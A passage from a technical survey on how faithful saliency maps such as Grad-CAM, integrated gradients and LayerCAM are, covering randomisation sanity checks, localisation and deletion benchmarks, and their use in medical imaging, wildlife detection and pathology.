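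*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) tested integrated gradients on Inception with and without its last step, which multiplies by the difference between image and baseline. After the weights were randomised, SSIM was about half as high without this step as with it, while rank correlation fell to near zero in both cases. Integrated gradients therefore depends on the weights, but a display that discards the signs can hide this.

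How the random weights are drawn might also affect the result. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suspect that their random weights made the network less smooth and the numerical integral in integrated gradients less accurate, so some of the change in a map could be numerical error. However, Adebayo and colleagues got the same results with two different distributions, so their main findings probably don't depend on this choice.

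### Why coarse and fine maps get different scores

In each window of two maps $A$ and $B$, the main formula for SSIM is

$$\frac{C_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{C_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{C_2 + 2\operatorname{cov}(A,B)}{C_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

where $m$ is a map's mean in the window, $v$ its variance, $\operatorname{cov}(A,B)$ the covariance of the two maps, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ small constants. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise does extremely well on this measure. Two unrelated noise maps have zero covariance, which brings the second fraction close to zero. A method whose maps are noisy can therefore seem very sensitive to the weights.

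Resolution also changes the score. The calculations below use maps scaled from 0 to 1, 7×7-pixel windows with equal means, and the usual $C_2 = 0.03^2$.

| Content of the two windows | Second fraction of SSIM |
|---|---|
| Unrelated pixel-level noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.01 |
| The same noise after one extreme pixel elsewhere has made rescaling shrink it tenfold | 0.53 |
| Enlarged 7×7 maps with opposite slopes, neighbouring cells differing by 0.1 | 0.84 |
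| Both blank | 1.00 |

Each window covers only a small part of a Grad-CAM cell, which is 32 pixels wide. The enlarged map is so smooth within a window that $C_2$ outweighs the variances, and even opposite slopes score as similar. Steeper opposite slopes would score lower. Grad-CAM's ReLU also leaves blank areas, and two maps match perfectly wherever both are blank.

In Adebayo and colleagues' SSIM plot for Inception v3, Grad-CAM scores near the top, close to guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which both failed. Grad-CAM would also have failed on SSIM alone, but they counted it as passing because its maps visibly changed.

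Rank correlation varies more by chance when maps have fewer independent values. For two unrelated maps, it typically differs from zero by about 0.14 with 49 independent values and by about 0.004 with 50,176. Enlarging the 7×7 maps to image size doesn't reduce this variation, because interpolation adds no independent values. A correlation of 0.15 on one image would therefore be unremarkable for Grad-CAM but strong evidence of similarity for a pixel-level map.

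Input gradients have a few extreme pixels, and whether the program caps these before rescaling (second row of the table) can change the score more than randomising the network does. Binder and colleagues instead divide each map by the square root of its mean squared value, which is less sensitive to a single pixel. Artefacts can also raise the score. Padmanabhan and colleagues attribute guided backpropagation's high SSIM on Faster R-CNN to a checkerboard pattern in its maps.

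A fairer comparison of methods would average all maps down to the same grid, keep their signs, and report how similar each method's maps are for two separate random networks. This similarity measures how much the image and the method alone make maps alike.

### What survives randomisation

Even a perfect map might change only slightly after the top layers become random, because the lower layers still respond to the same parts of the image. Binder and colleagues proved that large activations tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit with random, normally distributed weights receives a set of large activations, each at least $K$ times as big as any in a set of small ones. If the large set's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small set contributes more is at most

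$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\text{number of small activations}}{\text{number of large activations}}}$$

With $K = 5$, this is about 6% when there are equal numbers of large and small activations, and 17% when there are nine times as many small ones. Regions that strongly activate the trained layers will therefore usually dominate the map, regardless of which random layers follow.

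Skip connections preserve even more of the signal, because a ResNet adds each block's input to its output, which lets the signal bypass a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should therefore barely change, and adding noise to it would improve its result on the sanity check.

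They also found that the randomisation check and a removal test rank methods differently. For the removal test, they replaced the highest-scoring patches in 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies and recorded how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the input gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this test, but did worse than all three on the randomisation check.

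This evidence supports guided backpropagation less than it seems to. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and blurring its edges is likely to lower the probability of the correct class. A map that outlines the object, whichever class it is meant to explain, could therefore do well on this test.

Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation should be used only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map, not to rank the methods that pass. The formulas above support this conclusion, since noise and interpolation alone can produce most of the range of scores.

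### Repaired tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, to remove noise that would lower their similarity. It also randomises from the first layer upwards, so that the trained early activations do not survive.

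Averaging made the gradient-based methods look less sensitive to the weights and barely affected guided backpropagation. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure. It sorts a map's values into bins and computes the entropy $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The score is the relative rise in entropy when the whole network becomes random:

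$$\frac{\xi(\text{random network}) - \xi(\text{trained network})}{\xi(\text{trained network})}$$

If 85% of a map's pixels are in one of four bins and 5% are in each of the others, its entropy is 0.59. Four equally full bins give 1.39, so a change from the first map to the second scores 1.36, which is the rise in entropy divided by the starting entropy. A method that always returns the same kind of noise has high entropy before and after randomization, so it scores about 0 and can't pass as it could under SSIM.

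For a network with 17 stages, the original MPRT needs 18 maps per image, Smooth MPRT with 50 copies needs 900, and Efficient MPRT needs two. Hedström and colleagues used Efficient MPRT to test ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was best on all four, and none reached the entropy of a random map.

The entropy score does not depend on where the values are in the map, so it would be 0 if randomisation moved every bright pixel to the opposite corner. The score is a particular problem for Grad-CAM, because random weights can make all the map's values negative, and the ReLU then leaves a blank map with zero entropy. The score would be −1, the worst possible, although the map had changed completely.

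A catalogue by DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists a test by Kindermans and colleagues (2019) that adds a constant to the image and adjusts the first layer's biases so that the values computed inside the network don't change. A good map should stay the same. If a pixel of 1 has a gradient of 3 and the shift adds 2, the gradient is still 3, but gradient times input rises from 3 to 9. Grad-CAM passes automatically because it uses only values computed inside the network.

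### Does the map change with the class?

Randomisation tests compare different networks, but a user often wants to know why one network chose "terrier" over "poodle". Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, test whether a method's maps distinguish between a network's two most probable classes. They started with 1,000 ImageNet images per network, kept those the network classified correctly, and measured how much the top 5% of pixels in the two classes' maps overlap. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below 50%. Ablation-CAM, one of the methods tested, weights each channel by how much the class score falls when that channel is removed.

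| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | no | yes | no | no |
| Grad-CAM++ | yes | yes | no | yes |
| LayerCAM | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ablation-CAM | no | yes | no | no |
| Score-CAM | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CASE | yes | yes | yes | yes |

CASE, their own method, removes from the target class's gradient $\gamma_u$ the part it shares with similar classes. They average the gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, which gives $\bar\gamma$, and compute

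$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle\gamma_u, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

The map is the product of this gradient and the activations, summed over channels, with negative values set to zero. Suppose one channel detects fur and another detects a terrier's beard. If $\gamma_u$ is (3, 1) and $\bar\gamma$ is (2, 0), the result is (0, 1), so only the beard channel remains. CASE needs four backward passes instead of one, but the extra computation is negligible at conv5 of ResNet-50. It also needs labelled validation images to find the confusable classes.

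The map now explains what separates the class from its rivals. It no longer explains the class score, because fur contributed three times as much to that score per unit of activation as the beard did. On ResNet-50, removing the top 5% of pixels lowered the class probability by 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, and the difference was not significant. On VGG-19, the drop was significantly smaller for CASE (0.132) than for LayerCAM (0.154).

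Failing this test is less serious than failing to change when the network's weights are randomized. The two most probable classes are often similar breeds or objects, and the same part of the photograph may support both, so faithful maps for the two classes could overlap by well over 50%. Comparing maps for the correct class and a random one, as Sixt and colleagues did, gives a clearer result, as does using photographs that contain both classes.

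Resolution also affects this check. The top 5% of a 224×224 map covers about two and a half of Grad-CAM's 49 cells on ResNet-50, so the result depends mostly on whether one peak moves. Noisy pixel-level maps would overlap by only about 5% and pass easily. A blank map has no top 5%, so the overlap depends on how the program breaks ties. This could be relevant to Score-CAM, which passed on three networks although Williamson and colleagues describe its maps as often identical or absent.

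DenseNet-201's good results depend on the target layer. Williamson and colleagues used its last convolution, and when they moved to the normalisation layer just before pooling, only CASE and Score-CAM still passed. They describe the last convolution's features as sparse and selective, because fewer than 20 of its channels are active on average. But in the standard DenseNet-201, that convolution outputs only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier. Maps from this layer can differ between classes and still leave out most of the evidence behind the class score.

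### What a pass establishes

A map is useful for debugging only if it depends on the part of the network that might be wrong. If a programming error assigned the final layer's weights to the wrong classes, a method that doesn't use that layer would still produce a neat outline of the object, and the user would see nothing unusual. Full randomisation, randomisation of the final layer alone and a change of class all test for this dependence without retraining. The tester should also confirm that the class score changed, because otherwise there is no reason to expect a different map.

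None of these tests can establish faithfulness, because they check whether the map changes, not whether the change is correct. A program that seeded a random-number generator with the weights and the class number, then returned the resulting noise as its map, would pass all three. Grad-CAM also passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, but on Taimeskhanov and colleagues' modified VGG-16 it highlighted a strip of the image that could not affect the output.

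## Is a sharper map a more faithful one?

A method can pass every randomisation test and still put its fine detail in the wrong places. Comparing coarse and fine maps ought to reveal this, but the usual comparison sets Grad-CAM at the last layer against gradient methods at the pixels, so it changes both the method and the layer. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) separated the two by running every method at the same layers. They repeated the tests on deeper networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023).

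### How much of the network a map explains

Rao and colleagues write a network as two functions, one applied after the other:

$$f(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big)$$

An attribution method explains $f_{\text{explain}}$ and takes the output of $f_{\text{pre}}$ as given. If the method works at the pixels, $f_{\text{pre}}$ is the identity and the method has to explain the whole network. Grad-CAM at conv5 of ResNet-50 explains only the average pooling and one linear layer, because $f_{\text{pre}}$ contains every convolution.

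Grad-CAM therefore solves a much easier problem. By conv5, some channels already respond to whole object parts, and the method only has to weight them. If its map localises an object better than an input-gradient map does, this may be because the last convolutional layer has already separated the objects.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

To measure localisation, Rao and colleagues joined four ImageNet photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid of 448×448 pixels. They used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. For the class of one photograph, they computed the share of positive attribution that fell on it:

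$$L = \frac{\text{positive attribution in the target quarter}}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}}$$

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. They made 2,000 maps with each method and applied the methods at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. The first paper tested VGG11 and ResNet18, and the second added five networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152.

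At the pixel level, the input gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients assigned positive attributions outside the target quarter almost as often as inside it. Grad-CAM did no better at this level. On VGG19, most CAM methods had a median pixel-level score below 0.25, and their maps traced edges in all four photographs.

At the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input localised about as well as Grad-CAM, so the apparent gap between the methods came from the choice of layer. Integrated gradients and gradient times input improved steadily with depth, while Grad-CAM stayed poor until close to the last layer. The plain gradient still localised worse than the other three methods at the last layer. In networks with global average pooling, its value there is the same at every location, so it cannot localise.

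The other three methods agree partly because they are mathematically equivalent on some networks. On ResNets and GoogLeNet, gradient times input at the last layer, summed over channels, equals the CAM map, and so does integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. The methods could have disagreed only on the VGG networks. On VGG19, Rao and colleagues found that the three methods' localisation scores at the last layer were strongly correlated across the grids, which is evidence that the methods behave alike.

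### Regions that cannot matter

On these grids, attribution outside the target quarter can be correct. If two quarters show different breeds of dog, the fur in one can raise the score for the other breed. Rao and colleagues ruled this out with a second test, DiFull. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the classifier, so the other three photographs cannot affect the class score in question, and any attribution to them is wrong. The bottom-right photograph belongs to the same class as the top-left one, which exposes methods that highlight a class wherever it appears.

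| Method | At the pixels | At the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients | passes | passes |
| LayerCAM | passes | passes |
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM | fails | fails, highlighting both photographs of the class |
| Occlusion (covering one small square at a time) | passes | passes, with slightly lower scores |
| RISE | noisy | noisy |

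The gradient methods pass because the gradient is exactly zero in the disconnected quarters. Grad-CAM fails because it averages the gradient over the whole grid. Suppose the classifier for the top-left quarter averages each channel over $n$ locations and gives channel $k$ a weight of $w_k$. The gradient is $w_k/n$ in that quarter and 0 in the other three, so its mean is $w_k/(4n)$, and Grad-CAM weights the channel by this mean at every location. If the two photographs of the class activate the channels equally, they get equal attributions and $L$ cannot exceed 0.5.

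Highlighting both photographs would be correct for an ordinary ResNet-50, so the failure matters only for networks such as VGG-16, whose final layers treat locations differently. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the size of the failure on their VGG-16, which cannot use the bottom 24% of the image. They made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the part the network can use and another of the same class in the strip it cannot. They divided the map's magnitude in the strip (the square root of its summed squares) by that of the whole map. A uniform map would score 49%. Grad-CAM scored 23% and 22% on the two sets, Grad-CAM++ about 29% on both, and HiResCAM 0%.

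DiFull is a weak test of faithfulness. Random noise would pass if it stayed inside the target quarter, and guided backpropagation passes even though its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomized. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot check attributions within the target quarter, and call a good result necessary but not sufficient.

Rao and colleagues also show that a fine map can localise well and still be wrong. Layer-wise relevance propagation, with a rule that counts only positive contributions, scored highly on the grids at every layer. They then inserted a layer with two extra units that add up the activations of the disconnected quarters with opposite signs. The two contributions cancel, so the network's output stays the same for every image. But the rule counts only the positive contribution, so nearly all the attribution moved into the disconnected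 quarters.

### What blurring a fine map does to its score

Pixel-level gradient maps pass the disconnection test but do badly on ordinary grids, and Rao and colleagues suspected that noise was the cause. They blurred the finished maps with a Gaussian kernel $K$ pixels wide and a standard deviation of $K/4$, which requires no extra passes through the network. On VGG11 and VGG19, wider kernels improved the localisation of integrated gradients. With $K = 257$, integrated gradients computed at the input localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Scores on DiFull fell slightly because the blur spreads some attribution into neighbouring quarters.

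Blurring also made the pixel-level maps succeed and fail on the same grids as Grad-CAM. The table shows the rank correlation between their localisation scores and Grad-CAM's at the last layer.

| Kernel width | Integrated gradients, VGG19 | Integrated gradients, ResNet152 | Gradient times input, VGG19 | Gradient times input, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
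| 33 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 129 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 257 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

These figures compare one score per grid, not individual pixels, so a correlation of 0.78 does not mean that the maps look alike. They also show that the kernel width matters a lot, although Rao and colleagues say that one of the method's advantages over SmoothGrad is that it has no hyperparameters to select.

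A small example shows why blurring can help. Suppose a linear classifier takes eight pixels as input, four on the object and four on the background. The first row gives each pixel's exact contribution to the class score, which totals 4.

| Map | Object | Background | Positive attribution on the object | Class score after deleting the top four pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact contributions | 5, −3, 5, −3 | 4, −4, 4, −4 | 56% | −14 |
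| Averaged over pairs | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Absolute values, averaged over pairs | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 50% | depends on how the program breaks ties |

The background's net contribution is zero, but the localisation score ignores negative values, so it counts the background's two 4s. Averaging before scoring lets the positive and negative values cancel. As the third row shows, averaging cannot help a map that has no negative values. FullGrad and the usual input-gradient map have none because both take absolute values.

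Grad-CAM does much of this cancelling automatically. At each location, which covers a wide patch of the image, it adds up positive and negative evidence from all channels before setting negative values to zero. Part of its advantage on the grids therefore probably comes from its coarseness. The test also tolerates blur well, because the score depends only on which quarter of the grid the attribution falls in. Each quarter is 224 pixels wide, while a kernel with $K = 257$ has a standard deviation of only 64 pixels.

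Blurring did not improve gradient times input on ResNet18 or on VGG11 with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues explain that batch normalisation centres the values entering each layer around zero, which makes their signs almost random. The biases then determine whether the evidence counts for or against the class, but gradient times input omits them. Grabska-Barwińska's measurements on ResNet-50, where the biases' contribution was often larger than the entire class score, fit this explanation.

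### How a measure can favour one resolution

In the eight-pixel example, which map ranks higher depends on the measure. Deleting each map's top four pixels lowers the class score much further for the exact map, so it does better on a deletion test, but the averaged map has the better localisation score. The exact map is correct for single pixels, and the averaged map is correct for pairs.

The pointing game also favours the averaged map. If one background pair in the example were 6 and −6, the exact map would peak on the background and miss, while the averaged map would still hit. Blurring removes isolated peaks, and the game does not penalise a map for spreading past the object's edge. *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2024) pairs the game with attribution localisation, which does penalise the spread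 because it measures how precisely the map stays inside the object's outline. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM gave very similar results in that study. This is expected with average pooling, which ResNet-50 and MobileNetV3 both normally use, and has no bearing on resolution.

How deletion damages an image also depends on the map's resolution. Deleting the top pixels of a speckled map leaves small holes scattered over the photograph, while deleting those of a Grad-CAM map removes a few large patches. The network may respond differently to these two kinds of damage, regardless of what evidence they remove.

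Retraining gets the network used to images with deleted pixels, but as Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) point out in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, it also changes the model and lets the positions of the deleted pixels reveal the class. Blanking out a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole, which a network can learn to recognise. Deleting pixels according to a sharp map leaves a more recognisable hole than using a 7×7 map, so the sharp map could score worse because its outline is accurate. This effect could easily outweigh gaps as small as those in Mundhenk and colleagues' retraining scores for SMOE Scale.

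### Tests that control the answer

Hesse and colleagues designed a test that avoids unfamiliar damage without training a separate network for each method:

1. Fine-tune the network on images, half of which have one random patch blanked out. The patch's position does not depend on the image, so it carries no information about the class.
2. Divide a test image into 16 patches and record how far the class score falls when each one is blanked out.
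3. Add up the attributions within each patch.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the falls and the sums, and average it over all test images.

Fine-tuning barely changed ResNet-50. Its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.9%, and its target-class probabilities differed from the original network's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

They compared the results with three other tests. One deletes single patches without fine-tuning the network, and another deletes more and more of the image. The third uses FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated bird images that the same researchers published in 2023. Deleting individual body parts shows which ones the network relies on. As in the fine-tuned test, the training images match the altered test images. Higher scores are better in every column.

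| Method | Single patches, original network | Single patches, fine-tuned network | Gradual deletion | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 | 0.537 | 0.555 |
| LayerCAM | 0.302 | 0.192 | 0.523 | 0.554 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.162 | 0.587 |
| Integrated gradients, uniform baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.198 | 0.562 |
| Input gradient | 0.183 | 0.127 | 0.196 | 0.517 |

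The CAM methods lead in the two tests with unfamiliar damage, and integrated gradients leads in the two tests without it. The first two columns are the most informative because they differ only in the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered Grad-CAM's score by 0.106 and that of integrated gradients with the uniform baseline by 0.006, which reversed their order. Much of Grad-CAM's lead on the original network therefore seems to come from how that network reacts to blank patches.

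The gaps are small once the network has been trained on images with similar damage. Grad-CAM trails by 0.019 on ImageNet and by 0.032 on FunnyBirds, and the better baseline for integrated gradients differs between the two datasets. LayerCAM's lower score on ImageNet is also hard to attribute to resolution. If LayerCAM used only the last layer, it had the same grid as Grad-CAM, and the difference would come from discarding negative gradients.

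Deleting one patch at a time misses evidence that appears twice. If a photograph shows two dogs, covering either one may hardly lower the score for "dog", even though the network uses both.

### Twenty measures and no agreement

A single test can favour one resolution, so one remedy is to use many tests. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 methods using 20 measures, eleven of them for faithfulness. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers photographs, retinal scans, satellite images and 3D data. In their example, which pairs one network with one dataset, the ranks of Grad-CAM and integrated gradients among the 17 methods varied widely from one faithfulness measure to another.

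Klein and colleagues also tested whether the measures agreed on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. On image data, they did in only about 27% of cases for gradient times input and Score-CAM. For expected gradients (another name for Gradient SHAP), they did in a large majority of cases. A paper that relies on one or two measures may therefore report a ranking that would change under other measures.

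Three of the measures score how concise a map is, and their bias is the opposite of the pointing game's. They treat each pixel separately and give better scores to maps that mark fewer pixels. The CAM methods therefore scored as more complex than others, although Klein and colleagues judged the CAM maps to be more localised and less noisy. The measures' designers introduced them on very small images, where single pixels matter more.

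Other comparisons are also inconclusive. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) summarises a study of seven methods by Li and colleagues, in which Grad-CAM and RISE did well on most measures but no method was consistently best. Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on CAM methods in 2026. They describe evaluation in the field as fragmented and warn against comparing figures from different protocols.

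FullGrad was not included in Rao and colleagues' tests, Hesse and colleagues' tests or LATEC. Wall and colleagues included it in their 2025 comparison, but they measured faithfulness with ordinary insertion and deletion, as Dekdegue and colleagues did for Grad-CAM and Fusion-CAM in their 2026 study. The scores in both studies therefore mix a map's quality with the network's reaction to altered images.

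### Can fine detail be as faithful as a coarse map?

There is a good theoretical case for explaining the whole network, because a method that starts from the last layer cannot show how the earlier layers used the image. HiResCAM's map for Taimeskhanov and colleagues' modified VGG-16 illustrates the problem. The map put nothing in the unseen strip, but it was blank over 61% of the image, and only 24% of the image had no influence on the class score. The other 37% of the image that it left blank could affect the score through the overlapping filters.

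Experiments partly support the case. Expected gradients, which works at the pixel level, was the best method overall in LATEC. Hesse and colleagues found that all methods tended to do worse on deeper ResNets. Integrated gradients with the uniform baseline tended to be best for networks that are hard to explain, while Grad-CAM and its close variant XGrad-CAM tended to be best for easier ones. They suggest that the last layer may be enough to explain a simple network, while a more complex one requires a method that considers every layer.

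However, these results are for sums over patches, so they don't show that the detail within a patch is right. With 16 patches, each is 56 pixels wide, compared with 32 pixels for a Grad-CAM cell on ResNet-50. When Hesse and colleagues used 64 patches, each 28 pixels wide, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06. Some of that drop may come from the test itself, because covering such a small area often barely changes the class score, which makes the ranking unreliable. Either way, the test provides almost no evidence that the maps are correct at the scale of a Grad-CAM cell, let alone a pixel.

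A clean appearance is not a sign of accuracy either. SmoothGrad, which is designed to remove speckle, lowered the score of integrated gradients with the zero baseline from 0.196 to 0.049 in the 16-patch test. Klein and colleagues also found that it brought no substantial gain in faithfulness. Taking absolute values, which many programs do before displaying a map, lowered the score of integrated gradients with the uniform baseline from 0.255 to 0.125. This drop is expected from the eight-pixel example, because positive and negative values within a patch can no longer cancel.

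A map can score well on this test, so the test alone doesn't explain the low scores. The built-in maps of BagNet-33, a network that classifies small patches of the image separately and averages the results, scored 0.797. The best map for an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.255, so both the coarse and the fine methods miss most of what determines which patches matter to that network.

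## How do practitioners choose a method?

In the best-documented cases, practitioners chose an attribution method because it was fast, was available in software, or produced maps that agreed with experts' outlines. None of these criteria shows that a map is faithful, which matters more in some cases than in others.

### Chest X-rays

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients, on 10 findings in the CheXpert test set, which had 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same findings as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 26.6% lower than the benchmark radiologists', and its hit rate in the pointing game was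 29.4% lower.

The gap was widest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower. For consolidation, which is often large and diffuse, Grad-CAM beat the radiologists by 56.1%. Its overlap fell as findings became smaller, longer or more irregular. Saporta and colleagues suspect the enlargement from a 14×14 grid to about 2,000×2,000 pixels, which makes each cell about 143 pixels wide. (A DenseNet-121 normally has a 10×10 grid for the 320-pixel images they used, and the cells would then be 200 pixels wide.)

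The comparison does not show that Grad-CAM explains the network best. The researchers smoothed the integrated-gradients maps with a filter 100 pixels wide before measuring overlap, but they measured the hit rate from the single highest pixel, which noise can easily move. They also note that their results cannot show whether poor localisation occurs because the network relies on the wrong region or because the map misrepresents the network. For example, the network recognised support devices such as pacemakers and tubes almost perfectly, yet the Grad-CAM peak fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

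Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) also tested repeatability in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. According to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, they trained two copies of InceptionV3 from different random starting weights and found that the similarity of the copies' maps varied a lot between methods. *In-Depth Evaluation* itself compared seven methods on eye photographs and generally found median correlations between 0 and 0.25 for pairs of VGG19 or InceptionV3 networks. Two networks can reach the same accuracy using different evidence, so low repeatability doesn't prove that the maps are wrong. But a hospital that retrains its classifier cannot assume that the old maps still apply. Arun and colleagues recommend a detection or segmentation model for locating abnormalities.

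In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at a second American hospital and at two hospitals in Vietnam. Each network made 303,768 decisions, and 47% to 66% of its positive findings were false alarms. For each decision, they divided the share of attribution inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. A map unrelated to the chest's position would score about 1.

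This ratio hardly separated correct findings from false alarms. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ratio scored 0.484 for DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM maps at the training hospital, while the network's own confidence scored 0.646. Adding the ratio to an error detector based on confidence improved it by at most 0.011. It made DenseNet-121's detector worse on the Vietnamese X-rays, because predictions with concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital but more often right in Vietnam. The maps had passed a randomisation test, which showed that they depended on the network's weights, but this did not make them useful for detecting errors.

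Chapagai and colleagues argue from the class activation map (CAM) formula that DenseNet-121's map cannot be independent evidence about whether the class score is right. The network ends in global average pooling, so the map is that score split by location. Their ratio is a coarse measure, however, because it counts a false alarm inside the lungs as plausible. A radiologist looking at the same map might notice more.

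*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists assessed 912 CT images more accurately with Grad-CAM (99.9%) than without it (96.7%). They always saw the heatmaps on the second reading, so familiarity with the scans could explain part of the gain. The heatmaps also show what the network found, so some of the gain may come from having a second opinion rather than from the explanation. The few lesions that the maps missed or marked weakly were typically under 3 mm across or low in contrast.

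### Seals in drone photographs

In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) trained Faster R-CNN, an object detector, to find harbour seals in photographs from Glacier Bay National Park. The seals are often small, faint or partly hidden, so the researchers chose HiResCAM and LayerCAM over Grad-CAM to get maps with more spatial detail.

However, they applied both methods at the last block of the detector's ResNet-50, where a 640×640-pixel image has a 20×20 grid with cells 32 pixels wide. Grad-CAM would have produced a map with the same grid. A finer map would have required an earlier layer, such as conv3 with its 80×80 grid, for which LayerCAM is suited.

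The choice still makes sense for a different reason. HiResCAM and LayerCAM keep the gradient's value at each position, while Grad-CAM averages it across the image. A detector's score for one seal depends mostly on the area around that seal, so the gradient varies with position. Averaging it could make Grad-CAM highlight all the other seals in the photograph too, similar to its error on Rao and colleagues' disconnected grids.

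| Method | Attribution inside the labelled boxes | Boxes hit by the map's peak |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 67.7% | 125 of 132 |
| HiResCAM | 58.6% | 92 of 132 |
| LIME | 48.8% | 122 of 132 |

LIME hides groups of similar neighbouring pixels and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Resolution cannot explain the difference between LayerCAM and HiResCAM, because both used the same layer. LayerCAM discards negative gradients, so seals may stay bright in its maps where HiResCAM's positive and negative terms cancel.

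The researchers also covered parts of each seal and found that the detector's confidence fell by 0.97 on average. This is good evidence that the detector relies on the seals, but it is a weak test of the two CAM methods, because the researchers used a separate search to choose which parts to cover. The maps were most useful for false alarms, where they showed the detector responding to patches of black ice. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding more pictures of black ice without seals to the training data, and a coarse map is enough to support that decision.

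### Microscope slides

In computational pathology, image size restricts the choice. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a survey of more than 100 studies, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) report that integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE often take hours per slide, which pushes most researchers towards Grad-CAM or maps of a network's attention weights.

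A slide of one billion pixels divides into about 20,000 tiles of 224×224. Myana and colleagues' timings imply 0.32 seconds per image for 200-step integrated gradients, so one slide would take about 1.8 hours, and many slides are larger.

Innani and colleagues recommend choosing a method according to the question being asked. They suggest CAM or Grad-CAM for locating the evidence a network used, or LIME or RISE if the network's internals are inaccessible. They suggest integrated gradients or relevance propagation for estimating how much each feature contributed. They recommend testing whether a region influences the output by altering it, preferably by blurring it or filling it with neighbouring tissue rather than covering it with a black square, which resembles nothing on a real slide.

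They also advise reporting results from at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method, and describing any disagreement. This is sensible because the two kinds fail in different ways. Agreement between similar methods, such as Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, is much weaker evidence. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) applied seven methods to chest X-rays and concluded that the network used anatomically relevant areas. One of the seven was guided backpropagation, which can outline anatomy even when the network's weights are random.

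### What the software offers

Three open-source libraries cover most of this work in PyTorch. Defaults can change between releases, so users should check the details below against the version they install.

The library pytorch-grad-cam has the widest choice of CAM methods, including Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, LayerCAM, Score-CAM and FullGrad. Users can switch methods by changing one word, so they can easily try several and keep the most attractive map. The library has no default target layer, but its documentation suggests the last block for ResNet-50, and many users copy that line. With that layer on a standard ResNet-50, switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM produces the same map.

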